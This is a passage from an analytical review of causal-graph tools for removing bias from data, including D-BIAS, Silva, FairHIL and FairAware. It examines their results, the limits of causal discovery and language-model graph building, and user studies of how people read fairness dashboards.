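In the synthetic hiring data, 26% of the men and 15% of the women got the job. In the paper's example, a data scientist named Jane finds a direct path from gender to the job and another through the applicant's major. Deleting the direct edge reduces the gap from 11 points to 6. Jane does not hold her company responsible for women's choice of major, but she also deletes gender → major because she does not want a model to learn the pattern, and the gap falls to between 1 and 2 points. The number of women with a computer science major rises from 135 to 389,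 while the number of men falls from 799 to 545. Rescaling keeps the total at 934. The new table therefore gives some applicants a major they did not study.

The third dataset contains 6,150 defendants from the COMPAS records. Ghai and Mueller deleted the edges from race to prior offences and from race to the degree of the charge because they judged both effects socially undesirable.

In the table below, the first figure in each pair comes from a baseline that only removes the protected attribute, and the second comes from D-BIAS. The outcome gap is the difference between the two groups' outcome rates in the data, in percentage points. Individual bias is the average percentage of a person's closest matches in the data who have a different outcome. The next two columns compare the two groups on how often a trained model wrongly predicts "no" and how often it wrongly predicts "yes". Distortion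 is how much the new records differ from the old ones, from 0 to 100%.

| Dataset | Outcome gap | Individual bias | False negative gap | False positive gap | Accuracy | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic hiring (gender) | 11.12 → 1.66 | 19.09 → 12.93 | 14.26 → 1.37 | 6.82 → 3.63 | 77% → 77% | 6% |
| Adult Income (gender) | 19.32 → 6.24 | 17.92 → 4.80 | 17.98 → 2.33 | 22.53 → 1.90 | 82% → 75% | 12% |
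| COMPAS (race) | 12.07 → 11.12 | 33.90 → 2.19 | 23.07 → 0.68 | 16.89 → 1.55 | 67% → 63% | 13% |

Ghai and Mueller's description of the loss of accuracy as small is too generous for the income data. The figures for men and women imply that about 25% of the sample earned more than $50,000, so a model that always predicted $50,000 or less would also be right about 75% of the time.

The large falls in individual bias are partly a product of the simulation. In the income and COMPAS data, Ghai and Mueller did not change any edge leading directly into the outcome, so D-BIAS adds no random term to it. Each person gets the outcome that is most likely under the fitted model, and people with similar records nearly always get the same one. A model trained on these regular outcomes will make few mistakes about anyone, which probably also explains much of the fall in the false negative and false positive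 gaps. In the hiring data, deleting the direct edge added randomness to the outcome, and individual bias fell much less.

In the COMPAS data, the outcome gap barely changed. One possible reason is that Ghai and Mueller deleted the edge between age and race while correcting the graph, before the debiasing stage. The PC algorithm had linked the two because the white defendants in the records were older on average than the Black defendants. Ghai and Mueller considered this a sampling bias and removed the edge early to avoid distorting the data unnecessarily. D-BIAS therefore left everyone's age unchanged, and if age helps to predict reoffending, the simulated outcomes still differ by race. If Ghai and Mueller had removed the edge in the debiasing stage, as they recommend for such edges elsewhere in the paper, D-BIAS would have simulated new values for either age or race.

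### New applicants

The outcome gaps in the table describe the simulated records. An employer trains a model on such records to use it on other people, whose records D-BIAS has not changed. In *DECAF*, van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) also make fair data by removing edges. They warn that a model can look fair when tested on part of the altered data and still disadvantage a group when used on real cases.

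This happens with the firm's scores even without distortion from rescaling. The user deletes gender → hours and gender → score. In the new table, men and women work equal hours, but each hour still adds the same amount to the score, so a formula fitted to this table keeps the firm's old weights for hours and experience. Next year's women will still have fewer hours and less experience than the men, and the formula will leave them 9 points behind, just as if the firm had only deleted gender. The user's decision that the hours path was unfair therefore doesn't change new applicants' scores.

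Van Breugel and colleagues avoid this by removing edges at the other end of the path. If a user wants predictions unrelated to gender, their method removes the edge to the outcome from every variable associated with gender in the real data. In the firm's case, that includes hours → score. Ghai and Mueller kept the corresponding edge in the income data, hours per week → income, as desirable. Without hours → score, a model could no longer distinguish between two men who work different hours. The alternative is to correct each new applicant's hours before scoring, as Chiappa and Gillam do.

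### When two paths share an edge

An edge can belong to several paths, and a user who thinks that only one of them is unfair may have no suitable edge to delete. Suppose that women in a trade have one qualification fewer than men on average. A qualification adds 3 points to an applicant's score because it improves their work. It also adds 1 point in another way, because managers have given the most visible projects to people with more qualifications, and the firm rewards experience of such projects. A user accepts the first effect and objects to the second:

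| Causal path | Points | User's label |
|---|---|---|
| gender → qualification → score | 3 | fair |
| gender → qualification → projects → score | 1 | unfair |

The user wants to remove 1 point and keep the 3 they consider fair, but deleting the shared edge, gender → qualification, removes all 4.

The user could instead weaken the shared edge by 25%. Leaving rescaling aside, this removes 1 point and leaves the right total gap of 3. But 0.75 of the point removed comes from the fair path and only 0.25 from the unfair one, which still carries 0.75 points. D-BIAS reports the gap between the groups, not the effect of each path, so its fairness figures would not show this error.

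Deleting the edge qualification → projects closes the unfair path and leaves the other unchanged. But it also breaks the link between qualifications and projects among men, where gender doesn't explain that link. D-BIAS would also replace everyone's record of projects with simulated values.

In some graphs, even this option is missing. Suppose gender affects experience both directly and through schooling, and experience affects the score both directly and through hours. There are then four paths from gender to the score, and every edge lies on two of them. A user who objects only to gender → schooling → experience → hours → score cannot delete any edge on that path without closing another path.

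Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, explain the general mismatch between edges and paths. An edge intervention sets a variable's value for one edge only, while a path intervention sets it for one whole path. Every edge intervention is also a path intervention, but some path interventions cannot be expressed as edge interventions, so a person who can change only edges cannot express every judgement about paths.

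Their results also partly justify editing edges. The path interventions that can't be expressed as edge interventions are the ones that run into the recanting witness problem, so a tool that let users label every path separately would often offer choices it could not carry out. But the problem does not arise in linear models, which D-BIAS already uses for numerical variables, so a version of D-BIAS could accept labels on whole paths for those variables.

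Other methods change data by path. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) define both kinds of discrimination as path-specific effects, measure them in past records and modify the records to remove them. Ghai and Mueller cite this work as an influence but object that such methods take as given the graph and the knowledge of which relationships are fair. D-BIAS gives the user control over both, but offers a cruder way to express a judgement about a path.

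In the income example, Ghai and Mueller themselves judged edges more than paths. They called gender → hours per week undesirable and hours per week → income desirable, although both edges belong to the same path. Judging edges suits the tool, but it is different from deciding whether gender should be allowed to affect income through hours.

### The user study

Ghai and Mueller asked 10 people to try D-BIAS and a simpler, automated tool in random order. Eight were graduate students and two were software engineers. Most had studied computer science, and they had no background in algorithmic fairness or data visualization. After a tutorial with the hiring data, they looked for gender bias in the income data and removed it. They then answered 13 questions about each tool on a five-point scale.

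Participants rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and interpretability but lower for usability, and they found it more mentally demanding. All of these differences were statistically significant. Several participants liked the control that the causal graph gave them, and one said, "It feels like I have a say". Two worried that a biased user could misuse the tool.

The automated tool had no causal graph, only one button to check for bias and another to remove it. Ghai and Mueller programmed the second button to wait briefly and then display the best results that D-BIAS could achieve, those with every unfair edge deleted. It ran no debiasing algorithm. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the interface on people's attitudes, because neither tool could produce better results than the other. However, the study therefore could not show whether human judgement leads to fairer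 or more accurate data than an automatic method.

The study also did not test whether people label paths well. Every participant completed all five tasks in D-BIAS, which included directing edges, finding variables that stood in for the protected attribute and debiasing the data. Ghai and Mueller designed each task to have a correct answer they could check. For the debiasing task, they had to decide in advance which edges were unfair. A participant who thought that women's shorter hours were a fair reason for lower pay would have disagreed with the answer key.

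The higher rating for accountability is also a narrow measure. One of its two questions asked whether the system or the participant's own input deserved the credit or blame for reducing bias. People who had spent several minutes deleting edges understandably took more of the credit than people who had pressed a button. Their answers show how responsible they felt, but nobody in the study had to justify a deletion to the people whose records it changed.

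## Judging a causal graph that may be wrong

A user with sensible views about discrimination can apply them carefully and still leave an unfair influence in the data, because a tool such as D-BIAS shows only the paths in its graph. Suppose the hiring firm's graph lacks the arrow from gender to weekly hours. The tool then lists two causal paths instead of three. A user who would have rejected all three can reject only the two shown, so the 5 points that run through hours stay in the scores. If the graph instead contains a false arrow, the user can delete an influence that never existed, and D-BIAS then replaces accurate records with simulated ones.

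### What causal discovery assumes

Causal discovery algorithms need assumptions to infer arrows from patterns of independence. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) lists four. The Markov assumption is that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects can provide more information about it. Sufficiency, which the PC algorithm requires, means that the table contains every common cause of the variables in it. Acyclicity rules out loops, such as long hours leading to promotion and promotion leading to longer hours. Faithfulness means that two variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so, not because two influences happen to cancel out.

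Cancellation is a particular risk with discrimination, because a penalty can offset a group's real advantage. Suppose a firm takes 3 points off every woman's score, but its female applicants have 1.5 more years of experience than the men, which adds 3 points. Scores also depend on an interview, in which men and women do equally well. Men's and women's scores then look the same, so the PC algorithm used in D-BIAS, given a table of gender, experience and score, finds that gender and score are independent and removes the edge between them. Its rules for directing arrows then produce gender → experience ← score. This graph has no causal path from gender to score, so the user has no path to label, even though the firm penalizes every woman.

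The user may notice that a score cannot influence experience an applicant already has, and reverse that arrow. D-BIAS would then show a red bar, its sign for a worse fit, because the new graph, which still lacks the direct arrow, no longer matches the data. Even the true graph, with all three arrows, would score slightly worse than the algorithm's graph because it is more complicated and fits no better.

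Exact cancellation is rare, but in a small sample a weak association can look like none. D-BIAS lets the user set the threshold for its independence tests. Ghai and Mueller use 0.01 and suggest 0.05 or 0.10 for smaller datasets. A higher threshold keeps more edges, so this setting affects which paths the user has to judge. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes point out in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (2019) that such searches generally provide no confidence interval for the graph.

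Even with unlimited data and every assumption satisfied, the PC algorithm only narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience* gives the example of X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. In all three, X and Z are associated, but the association disappears after controlling for Y. The number of possible graphs also grows very quickly with the number of variables, and six variables allow more than three million.

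We can rule out some graphs in an equivalence class by common sense, since nobody's gender depends on their working hours. Other graphs are harder to rule out. Suppose the women in a firm hold lower job grades and work shorter hours than the men. Managers may give fewer shifts to people in lower grades, or the firm may promote people who work long hours. If each pair of variables remains associated after controlling for the third, the records fit both explanations.

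### Different algorithms on the same data

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three algorithms on the Adult Income data: PC, Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) and Fast Causal Inference (FCI). GES adds arrows and then removes them to improve a score of the graph's fit. FCI resembles PC but allows for missing common causes, and leaves an arrow partly undirected when the data do not determine its meaning.

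PC produced a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and weekly hours. GES also produced the direct arrow from sex, but its graph had no path from race to salary. FCI left almost everything unresolved, and in its graph only marital status, of the four attributes that Zanna and colleagues examined (race, sex, age and marital status), had a fully directed path to salary.

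A user who started from the GES graph would therefore never have to decide whether an effect of race was fair. The absence of a path from race to pay means only that one procedure found none among the variables it had. Zanna and colleagues stress that it is not evidence that race has no effect on pay.

The direct arrow from sex matters especially for D-BIAS, which treats every direct path as unfair. Ghai and Mueller also began with PC, on a sample of the same data, but all four paths in their corrected graph were indirect. This arrow can therefore determine whether D-BIAS treats part of the pay gap as unfair before the user has labelled anything.

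Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, counted the paths from age, sex and race to salary in the Adult data. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025), they repeated the count on artificial data with similar variables, for which they had drawn the true graph themselves. They tried PC, GES, two methods that query a language model, and their own method, which combines a language model's answers with statistics. The figures for the artificial data are averages over four datasets.

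| Source of the graph | Direct paths, Adult data | Indirect paths, Adult data | Direct paths, artificial data | Indirect paths, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | unknown | unknown | 2 | 25 |
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Language model, pair by pair | 3 | 401 | 3 | 222 |
| Language model, one variable at a time | 0 | 11 | 3 | 44 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

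A user of the Adult data would have between 1 and 404 paths to judge, depending on the method. In the artificial data, PC and GES missed both true direct arrows, while the two simpler language-model methods added a false one from age to income. Zanna and Sano's method found both true arrows but few indirect paths. Zanna and Sano had also tuned its settings against the true graph, which nobody has when auditing real data.

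Changing the graph can remove mediators. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used the records of 299 heart failure patients and a graph they drew up with a medical expert. Of the 27 links in the expert's graph, PC and FCI each found 7, and the best of four algorithms found 10. In FCI's graph, every mediator between gender and death became a confounder except ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. A tool that listed causal paths from this graph would present only one mediator for users to judge.

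The estimated direct effect of gender on death changed from −6.9% to +3.2%, although neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The expert's graph is also an imperfect standard because it relies on one person's judgement and the medical literature, and it contains loops.

### Language models as graph builders

A language model is trained on a lot of text about medicine and work, so it might supply knowledge that a data table lacks. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They gave the model the names and descriptions of 11 variables from Alzheimer's research, but no data, and asked for a causal graph in three ways. In one, they asked about each pair of variables. In another, they asked for the effects of one variable at a time. In their own method, the model proposed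 three complete graphs, merged the best two and edited the result.

They ran each method five times and compared the results with a reference graph of 19 arrows. They also checked one path, sex → brain volume → score on a cognitive test, which is the only path from sex to the test score in the reference graph. Using 100 simulated records, they estimated its effect as −0.572, with a 95% interval from −0.695 to −0.440. A run's verdict was right if its graph also implied a clearly negative effect. The accuracy figure in the table runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both false and missing arrows.

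| Way of asking | Average accuracy of arrows | Runs with the true path | Runs with the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair by pair | 0.586 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| One variable at a time | 0.653 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Whole graphs | 0.691 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Twelve of the 15 runs gave the wrong verdict, with eleven showing no effect and one showing an effect in the opposite direction. The method with the most accurate graphs overall did worst on the path that mattered, because omitting sex → brain volume gets only one arrow in 19 wrong but removes the whole effect. All the first drafts contained at least one arrow from sex. The model was instructed to remove weakly justified arrows during editing, and in three runs it deleted every arrow from sex. One of those runs had contained the true path until then.

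Conventional algorithms were no more reliable. Three of the four found no path from sex to the test score. The fourth, GES, reached the right verdict by luck, because the effects of the nine paths in its graph largely cancelled out. Its estimate for the true path had the wrong sign.

A user may notice that sex has no arrows, as in four of the whole-graph runs. The false direct arrow in four of the pair-by-pair runs is harder to spot because it looks like any other arrow.

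The study covers one path in simulated data and one small model from July 2024, so it is poor evidence about what the best current models can do. But its practical advice doesn't depend on the model. Nagesh and colleagues recommend checking the particular paths an analysis depends on, as well as the graph's overall accuracy.

### Corrections that hide a judgement

D-BIAS relies on its user to catch the causal discovery algorithm's mistakes. Two of Ghai and Mueller's corrections show that a quick factual judgement can settle a question of fairness.

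Ghai and Mueller attributed the age gap between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS records to sampling bias and deleted the arrow between race and age while correcting the graph. They are right that race does not change when a person was born, but the table contains only criminal defendants. If police arrest Black people at younger ages, then race affects the ages of the people in the table. More records from the same county would show the same pattern, and an auditor might want to know about it.

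They also removed an edge between race and gender, noting that the data contained more men than women and, within each gender, more Black than white defendants. These unequal numbers do not explain the edge, because two variables are associated only if the proportions differ, for example if men make up a larger share of one racial group than of the other.

Ghai and Mueller also attributed the link between gender and marital status in the Adult data to sampling bias, but this time they deleted the arrow during debiasing, so D-BIAS replaced people's marital statuses with simulated ones. Deleting an arrow at that stage is meant to remove an influence that is real but unfair, and a link created by sampling bias is not a real influence.

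There may be another reason why most of the men in the table were married and most of the women single. If the table mostly covers people in paid work, and married women were less likely than married men to have a job, the pattern would appear even in a well-drawn census sample and would reflect how couples divided paid and unpaid work. Nabi and Shpitser, by contrast, removed the effect through marital status as unfair. The reason for the deletion matters to anyone who wants to challenge it, because population statistics could refute a claim about sampling but not a moral objection.

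D-BIAS would not help such a challenger much, because its log shows only changes made in the debiasing stage. The deletion of the age–race arrow would not appear there.

### Mechanisms missing from the table

Users of D-BIAS can add an arrow between two columns, but they cannot label a mechanism that has no column in the table. Zanna and colleagues give the example of unequal caring duties. If the data omit these duties, a person's employment history can look like a plain measure of qualification.

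In the hiring example, women work 5 fewer hours a week than men. Suppose they also spend 10 more hours a week caring for children and relatives, and each hour of care reduces paid work by 0.4 hours. Care then explains 4 of the 5 hours. Without a column for care, the user sees gender → hours → score, worth 5 points. With it, the user would see two paths:

- gender → care → hours → score, worth 4 points;
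- gender → hours → score, worth 1 point.

The original figure of 5 points was correct, but it combined two things that a user might judge differently. Someone who assumed the shorter hours were a preference might have accepted the whole path, but might still object to a rule that puts women at a 4-point disadvantage because they do more of the caring.

The figures themselves will be wrong if care also affects the score in another way. Suppose interviewers deduct 0.3 points for each weekly hour of care because they expect carers to be unreliable. This adds 3 points to the gap between men and women. An analyst who has no data on care will attribute part of this penalty to paid hours, because people with more caring duties work fewer hours. If the standard deviation among applicants of the same gender is 10 hours for care and, as before, 6 for paid hours, the estimated value of an hour's work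 rises from 1 point to 1.33.

| Causal path | True points | Estimate without care |
|---|---|---|
| Through hours | 5 | 6.7 |
| Through experience | 4 | 4 |
| Interviewers' penalty for care | 3 | not listed |
| Direct | 3 | 4.3 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

A user who labels the hours path fair now keeps 6.7 points, of which 1.7 are really a penalty for caring. The total is correct, so comparing it with the gap in the records would not reveal the mistake.

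Zanna and Sano included a hidden factor in their artificial data to represent privilege and access to institutions. It affects schooling, capital gains and working hours, and they mention family obligations as one of the unrecorded influences on hours. The hidden factor violates the sufficiency assumption of PC and GES, which may partly explain why both did so badly.

### Causal humility and Causal Cards

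Zanna and colleagues propose causal humility, the rule that an institution should give a causal claim authority in proportion to the evidence for it. Analysts must disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion, and other people must be able to challenge the claim when a plausible alternative graph leads to a different conclusion. "Unresolved" must count as a legitimate finding, and the institution must explain how the strength of the evidence affected what it did.

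To put this into practice, an analyst fills in a Causal Card, a record that accompanies the fairness analysis when it goes to the people who will act on it. The card has six parts, shown here with a summary of the example for the Adult data:

| Part of the card | Example for the Adult data |
|---|---|
| Decision context and claim | Whether race, sex, age and marital status have identifiable causal paths to salary; not for real-world use |
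| Causal graphs considered | The PC, GES and FCI graphs, without assuming that they are equally valid |
| Assumptions and omissions | Only fully directed paths count; the data do not directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education |
| Stability | The paths from sex and race depend on the algorithm |
| Strength of the claim | Assumption-sensitive or unresolved |
| Response | Nobody should assert or deny a discriminatory path on the basis of one graph |

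Each claim gets its own strength rating of stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, because the evidence may support one arrow in the graph well and leave another in doubt. For the hours path in the hiring example, the card would list caring duties as an omission, and the claim's rating would reflect that.

The card also separates the technical analysis from the institution's decision. Analysts record what the data support. The institution decides whether a path is permissible and how much uncertainty is acceptable, and it may need advice from domain experts, auditors, lawyers and the people affected. An employer may keep using a model despite an unresolved path, but that decision does not make the evidence stronger. Zanna and colleagues add that when the possible harm is serious, uncertainty may be a reason for precaution. In D-BIAS, by contrast, one person can correct the graph, judge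 the paths and download the new data in a single session.

Zanna and colleagues demonstrate the card on one dataset and do not test it with analysts, auditors or affected people, so nobody yet knows whether it would change a decision. They also have no general rule for which alternative graphs deserve consideration. This gap is serious because a critic can nearly always produce another graph, and an institution can dismiss any graph it dislikes as implausible. Their example probably exaggerates the disagreement, because they compare the algorithms' graphs without first correcting them with knowledge about work and pay.

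Zanna and colleagues warn that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want a system approved and emphasize it when they want to postpone a remedy. For example, an employer could cite the word "unresolved" on a card as a reason to leave a path uncorrected.

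## Interfaces that show path effects and what users understand from them

D-BIAS draws the causal graph with lines of different widths and colours. Each line stands for one arrow, but a user who wants to label a path has to judge a whole chain of arrows.

### What a screen can show about a path

For a path such as gender → weekly hours → score, an interface can show whether the path exists, how strong it is, whether it raises or lowers women's scores, which people it affects, and how the gender gap and the accuracy would change if the user blocked it. Most of this is hard to infer from the individual arrows.

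Suppose a tool measures the strength of each arrow from 0 to 1 and draws stronger arrows as thicker lines. In a linear graph, a path made of two arrows of strength 0.5 has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it is weaker than a direct arrow of strength 0.3, although both of its lines are thicker. The sign of a path is likewise the product of its arrows' signs. In the earlier variant with caring duties, women do more caring, caring reduces paid hours, and paid hours raise the score. In D-BIAS's colours, this path would have two green lines and one red one. The user would have to work out that the path lowers women's scores, and that it would raise them if two of its lines were red.

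Counting the people a path affects is even harder. The woman who scored 48 in the hiring example is competing for one job with a man who scores 54. Closing the hours path alone raises her score to 53, and closing the direct path alone raises it to 51, so the man still gets the job in both cases. Closing both paths raises her score to 56, and she gets the job. An interface that counted changed decisions one path at a time would not count hers under either path.

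Closing the hours path reduces the gap by 5 points, whichever other paths the user has closed. But the loss of accuracy does depend on those other paths (see the earlier calculation), so an interface has to recalculate it after every choice or show an average.

Some tools let users change one entry in a person's record and see whether the decision changes. This what-if query usually measures only the direct path. If the user changes the woman's gender but leaves her hours and experience alone, her score rises by 3 points, and the other 9 points of the gap don't appear.

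### Silva, FairHIL and FairAware

*Silva* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes the Silva tool as a sandbox in which data scientists and less experienced users can look for the sources of bias. An algorithm infers a causal graph from the data. The user picks the columns that a model may learn from, marks some of them as sensitive, and saves the selection as a group. Silva trains three kinds of model on each group and computes five measures of fairness for each model, giving 15 figures to compare with those of other groups. To find out what would happen without age, for example, the user saves a group that leaves age out.

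Leaving out a column is different from closing a path. If the hiring firm drops hours and fits a new formula to its old scores, the gap stays at 12 points, but the penalty for being a woman grows from 3 points to 8 because gender now acts as a proxy for hours. If the firm drops gender as well, each year of experience becomes worth 2.4 points instead of 2, and the gap is 4.8 points, although the experience path carried only 4. A Silva user would see fairness scores for both versions but not how the influence had moved.

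Silva's graph also leaves out information users need to judge a path. Its arrows don't show how strong each effect is, which two of the skilled participants in the user study asked for. Silva keeps large graphs readable by compressing long chains into summary nodes, which can hide the mediators that make a path fair or unfair.

Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, designed an interface for people who know the field but not the statistics. In 2020 they held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from a bank based in Italy, and showed both groups a simple causal graph. One data scientist said that gender affected the decision through the credit risk level, and that one had to ask whether that influence was "something that I'm willing to accept". This is almost exactly the task of labelling a path. A loan officer asked whether they could remove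 gender from the graph.

The resulting prototype, FairHIL, does not let users change the model, because Nakao and colleagues left that outside the scope of their work. It shows each column of the data as a box with a small bar chart of the acceptance rate for each value. Thicker lines between boxes show stronger relationships, and users can point at a line to see the number. They can combine columns, for example to see how many young foreign applicants there were and what share of them got a loan. They can also open individual applications and compare them. Marking a column or combination as "unfair" flags it for discussion.

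FairAware, the recruitment dashboard in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers designed it with staff at a large human resources company and filled it with 10,000 invented candidates. The main page gives each group of candidates an overall fairness score, a weighted sum of four measures. A separate causal page shows a graph of seven attributes and the fit score, which is the share of a vacancy's required skills that a candidate has.

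The lines in this graph show correlations, so they are a poor guide to causes. When the researchers generated the data, they gave women two fewer skills on average and made them more likely to have an employment gap. Employment gaps and fit scores are therefore correlated even if gaps have no effect on fit, because gender influences both. Skills are not among the seven attributes, so the graph cannot show gender → skills → fit score, the path that the researchers built into the data.

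The table compares these tools with D-BIAS.

| | Silva (2020) | FairHIL (2022) | D-BIAS (2022) | FairAware (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a line shows | Direction | Direction and strength | Direction, strength and sign | Direction and strength of correlation |
| What users see about people | Fairness scores for each saved group of columns | Numbers and acceptance rates for groups; individual applications | The gap between two groups | Fairness scores for groups of candidates |
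| What users can mark | A column as sensitive | A column as sensitive or unfair | An arrow to delete or weaken | An arrow as unacceptable |
| What the mark changes | The fairness scores | The colour of the column on the graph | The data | Nothing on the other pages |

Of the four, only D-BIAS changes the data in response to a user's judgement of an arrow. In FairAware, changing the weight of a fairness measure immediately changes the overall score, but marking an arrow as unacceptable changes none of the scores. People have little reason to think hard about a judgement that has no effect, so their marks on FairAware's arrows may not reliably show how they would label paths in a tool that acted on those labels.

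### Early studies of exploration and quick answers

In 2020, Yan and colleagues compared Silva with AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit that measures bias automatically. Thirty students, half of whom knew something about machine learning, completed the study. Each used one tool to look for bias in the Adult Income data and the other to look for it in the Berkeley admissions data. Yan and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, taking off marks for missing a biased attribute or naming an unbiased one. The average score was 0.63 with Silva and 0.35 with AI Fairness 360, and knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference. Participants rated the causal graph at 1.1 on a scale from −2 (not useful at all) to 2 (very useful).

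These scores depend on an answer key that presupposes which paths are fair. Yan and colleagues took it as established that the Berkeley data contain no bias against women, which requires choice of department to be a fair path. Bhadane and colleagues later found that the data cannot rule out a direct path either. A student who used Silva's graph to follow sex → department → admission and judged that path unfair would have lost marks for a defensible opinion. The study also compared whole tools rather than isolating the graph, so the graph may not explain all of the difference.

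A year later, three of Silva's four developers studied more closely how people work with such tools. In *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems*, Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski (2021) asked 12 undergraduates to think aloud while using two of three tools: Silva, AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool, which lets users edit a record and see how the model's prediction changes.

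With AI Fairness 360, participants mostly went straight from the recommendation to a conclusion. With Silva, they usually began with an idea from the causal graph, checked it against the fairness scores and went back to the graph with a new idea. One person started with assumptions quite different from the answer key, tested 14 hypotheses about the income data and ended up close to it.

The error rate was 54% with Silva, 75% with AI Fairness 360 and 89% with the What-If Tool. Gu and colleagues call this figure the false discovery rate but define it in passing as the percentage of attributes that participants labelled correctly. That definition would make Silva the worst of the three. Their conclusions make sense only if the figure counts mistakes, and even then Silva's users were wrong more than half the time.

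Silva's users gave better answers, but this did not make the tool more popular. Six of its eight users rated the causal graph highly, yet Gu and colleagues report that these same people preferred the other tool they had tried. One participant liked AI Fairness 360 because it "wasn't trial-and-error". Two participants misunderstood the relationships in Silva's graph, did badly on the questions and became frustrated. A study of twelve students is too small to establish a general pattern, but the result suggests that an organization that chooses a tool by asking users which one they like could reject the one that helps them answer better.

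Nakao and colleagues relied on users' opinions when they evaluated FairHIL with eight loan officers and nine data scientists. They chose not to measure success because they considered fairness too subjective to have a right answer. This avoids the problem with Silva's answer key but also leaves out questions that do have right answers, such as whether the graph contains a path from age to the loan decision.

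All 17 participants found the causal graph intuitive. One loan officer, who already believed that age mattered more than gender or citizenship, said of the graph, "it's like a confirmation". A graph inferred from data can be wrong, as the previous section showed, and a wrong graph that matched this officer's experience would have been just as reassuring. Half of the loan officers also had trouble understanding what a sensitive feature is. Participants who misunderstood the term often applied it to any column that strongly influenced the decision. Someone who makes this mistake with a path-labelling tool may choose income as the protected attribute and then judge the wrong set of paths.

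### What FairAware's users understood

The FairAware researchers tested users' understanding directly. They recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online for a session of about 70 minutes. After a tutorial, participants took a test on the dashboard and its fairness measures, spent about 17 minutes on three tasks, and took the same test again. The tasks were to find the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice, set the weights of the fairness measures, and name another attribute that might have contributed to the disadvantage.

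In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants identified the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute ("gender") instead of a group ("female"), and the remaining 14 were wrong. People who spent longer on the task did better, and successful participants were younger on average. Test scores did not predict success. The researchers attribute this to the dashboard showing at a glance which groups have the worst scores, so a person can pick out the right group without knowing what the scores measure.

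The median test score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards. Some of this small gain may come from answering the same questions twice, since there was no comparison group. The test is also weak evidence about whether people can read paths, because only two of its questions, worth 12% of the marks, concerned the causal graph. One asked which attributes would be affected if a certain attribute changed, which requires following the arrows, and the other asked which would be affected most. Most of the remaining marks depended on understanding the overall fairness score.

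Participants judged their own understanding poorly. How well they thought they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their score on the second test (0.26). Perceived understanding was more closely related to prior comfort with fairness measures (0.51), and it was lower among people who found the tasks demanding (−0.43). Neither prior comfort nor task effort was significantly related to the test score. Someone who feels sure about a label may therefore just find the screen familiar.

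HR employees did no better than job seekers on any of these measures, although they had passed a short quiz about their field to take part. HR employees with more years of experience were no better at finding the disadvantaged group than those with fewer. This is a reason not to assume that professionals can read such a dashboard without help. Their expertise could still help with labelling paths, because nobody asked them whether, say, an employment gap is a good reason to pass over a candidate, which is where a recruiter's knowledge would matter.

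The causal page did worst. Only 10 of the 70 participants, five from each group, used it for the third task, which the researchers had built it for. Sixteen people named it as the least helpful part of the dashboard. Seven named it as the most helpful, but only two of those seven had used it for the third task, and another two could not interpret the graph in the test. Five participants who complained that the graph was hard to interpret read it correctly.

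These results come from a single session with invented data and nothing at stake, and some participants rushed. People who label paths as part of their job might try harder. But most FairAware users avoided their causal graph even when they had a question to answer with it, and D-BIAS requires users to work through a causal graph before they can change anything.

### How the chart affects the judgement

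Even people who read a chart correctly may judge the same facts differently when they see them in another form. van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) tested this with 80 people online in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*. Participants decided whether an algorithm should use information such as a person's race or the length of a loan, considering five pieces of information for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and five for predicting whether a borrower would repay.

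Some participants saw a scatterplot with a point for each person, and others read a text that summarized the same data for three subgroups. Some people in each group also saw who had reoffended or repaid. Participants were less likely to include a piece of information when they saw it in a scatterplot than when they read the text. The size of this effect differed between demographic information and information specific to the field. Women judged the predictors less fair than men did, and people with more education judged them less fair than people with less education did.

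The experiment does not show which format led to better judgements. A scatterplot shows how much individuals within a group differ, and that variation may be a good reason to doubt a predictor. But a scatterplot is also harder to read, and people may reject a predictor because they cannot follow the plot. The two formats differed in both detail and appearance, so either difference could explain the result.

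Van Berkel and colleagues asked about single predictors, but the same problem could arise with paths. One interface might show the hours path as two thick lines, and another might state that women score 5 points lower because they work 5 fewer hours a week. If users rejected the path more often in one interface than in the other, the designer would have influenced what stays in the data without labelling any paths.

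### Judging fairness with a causal graph available

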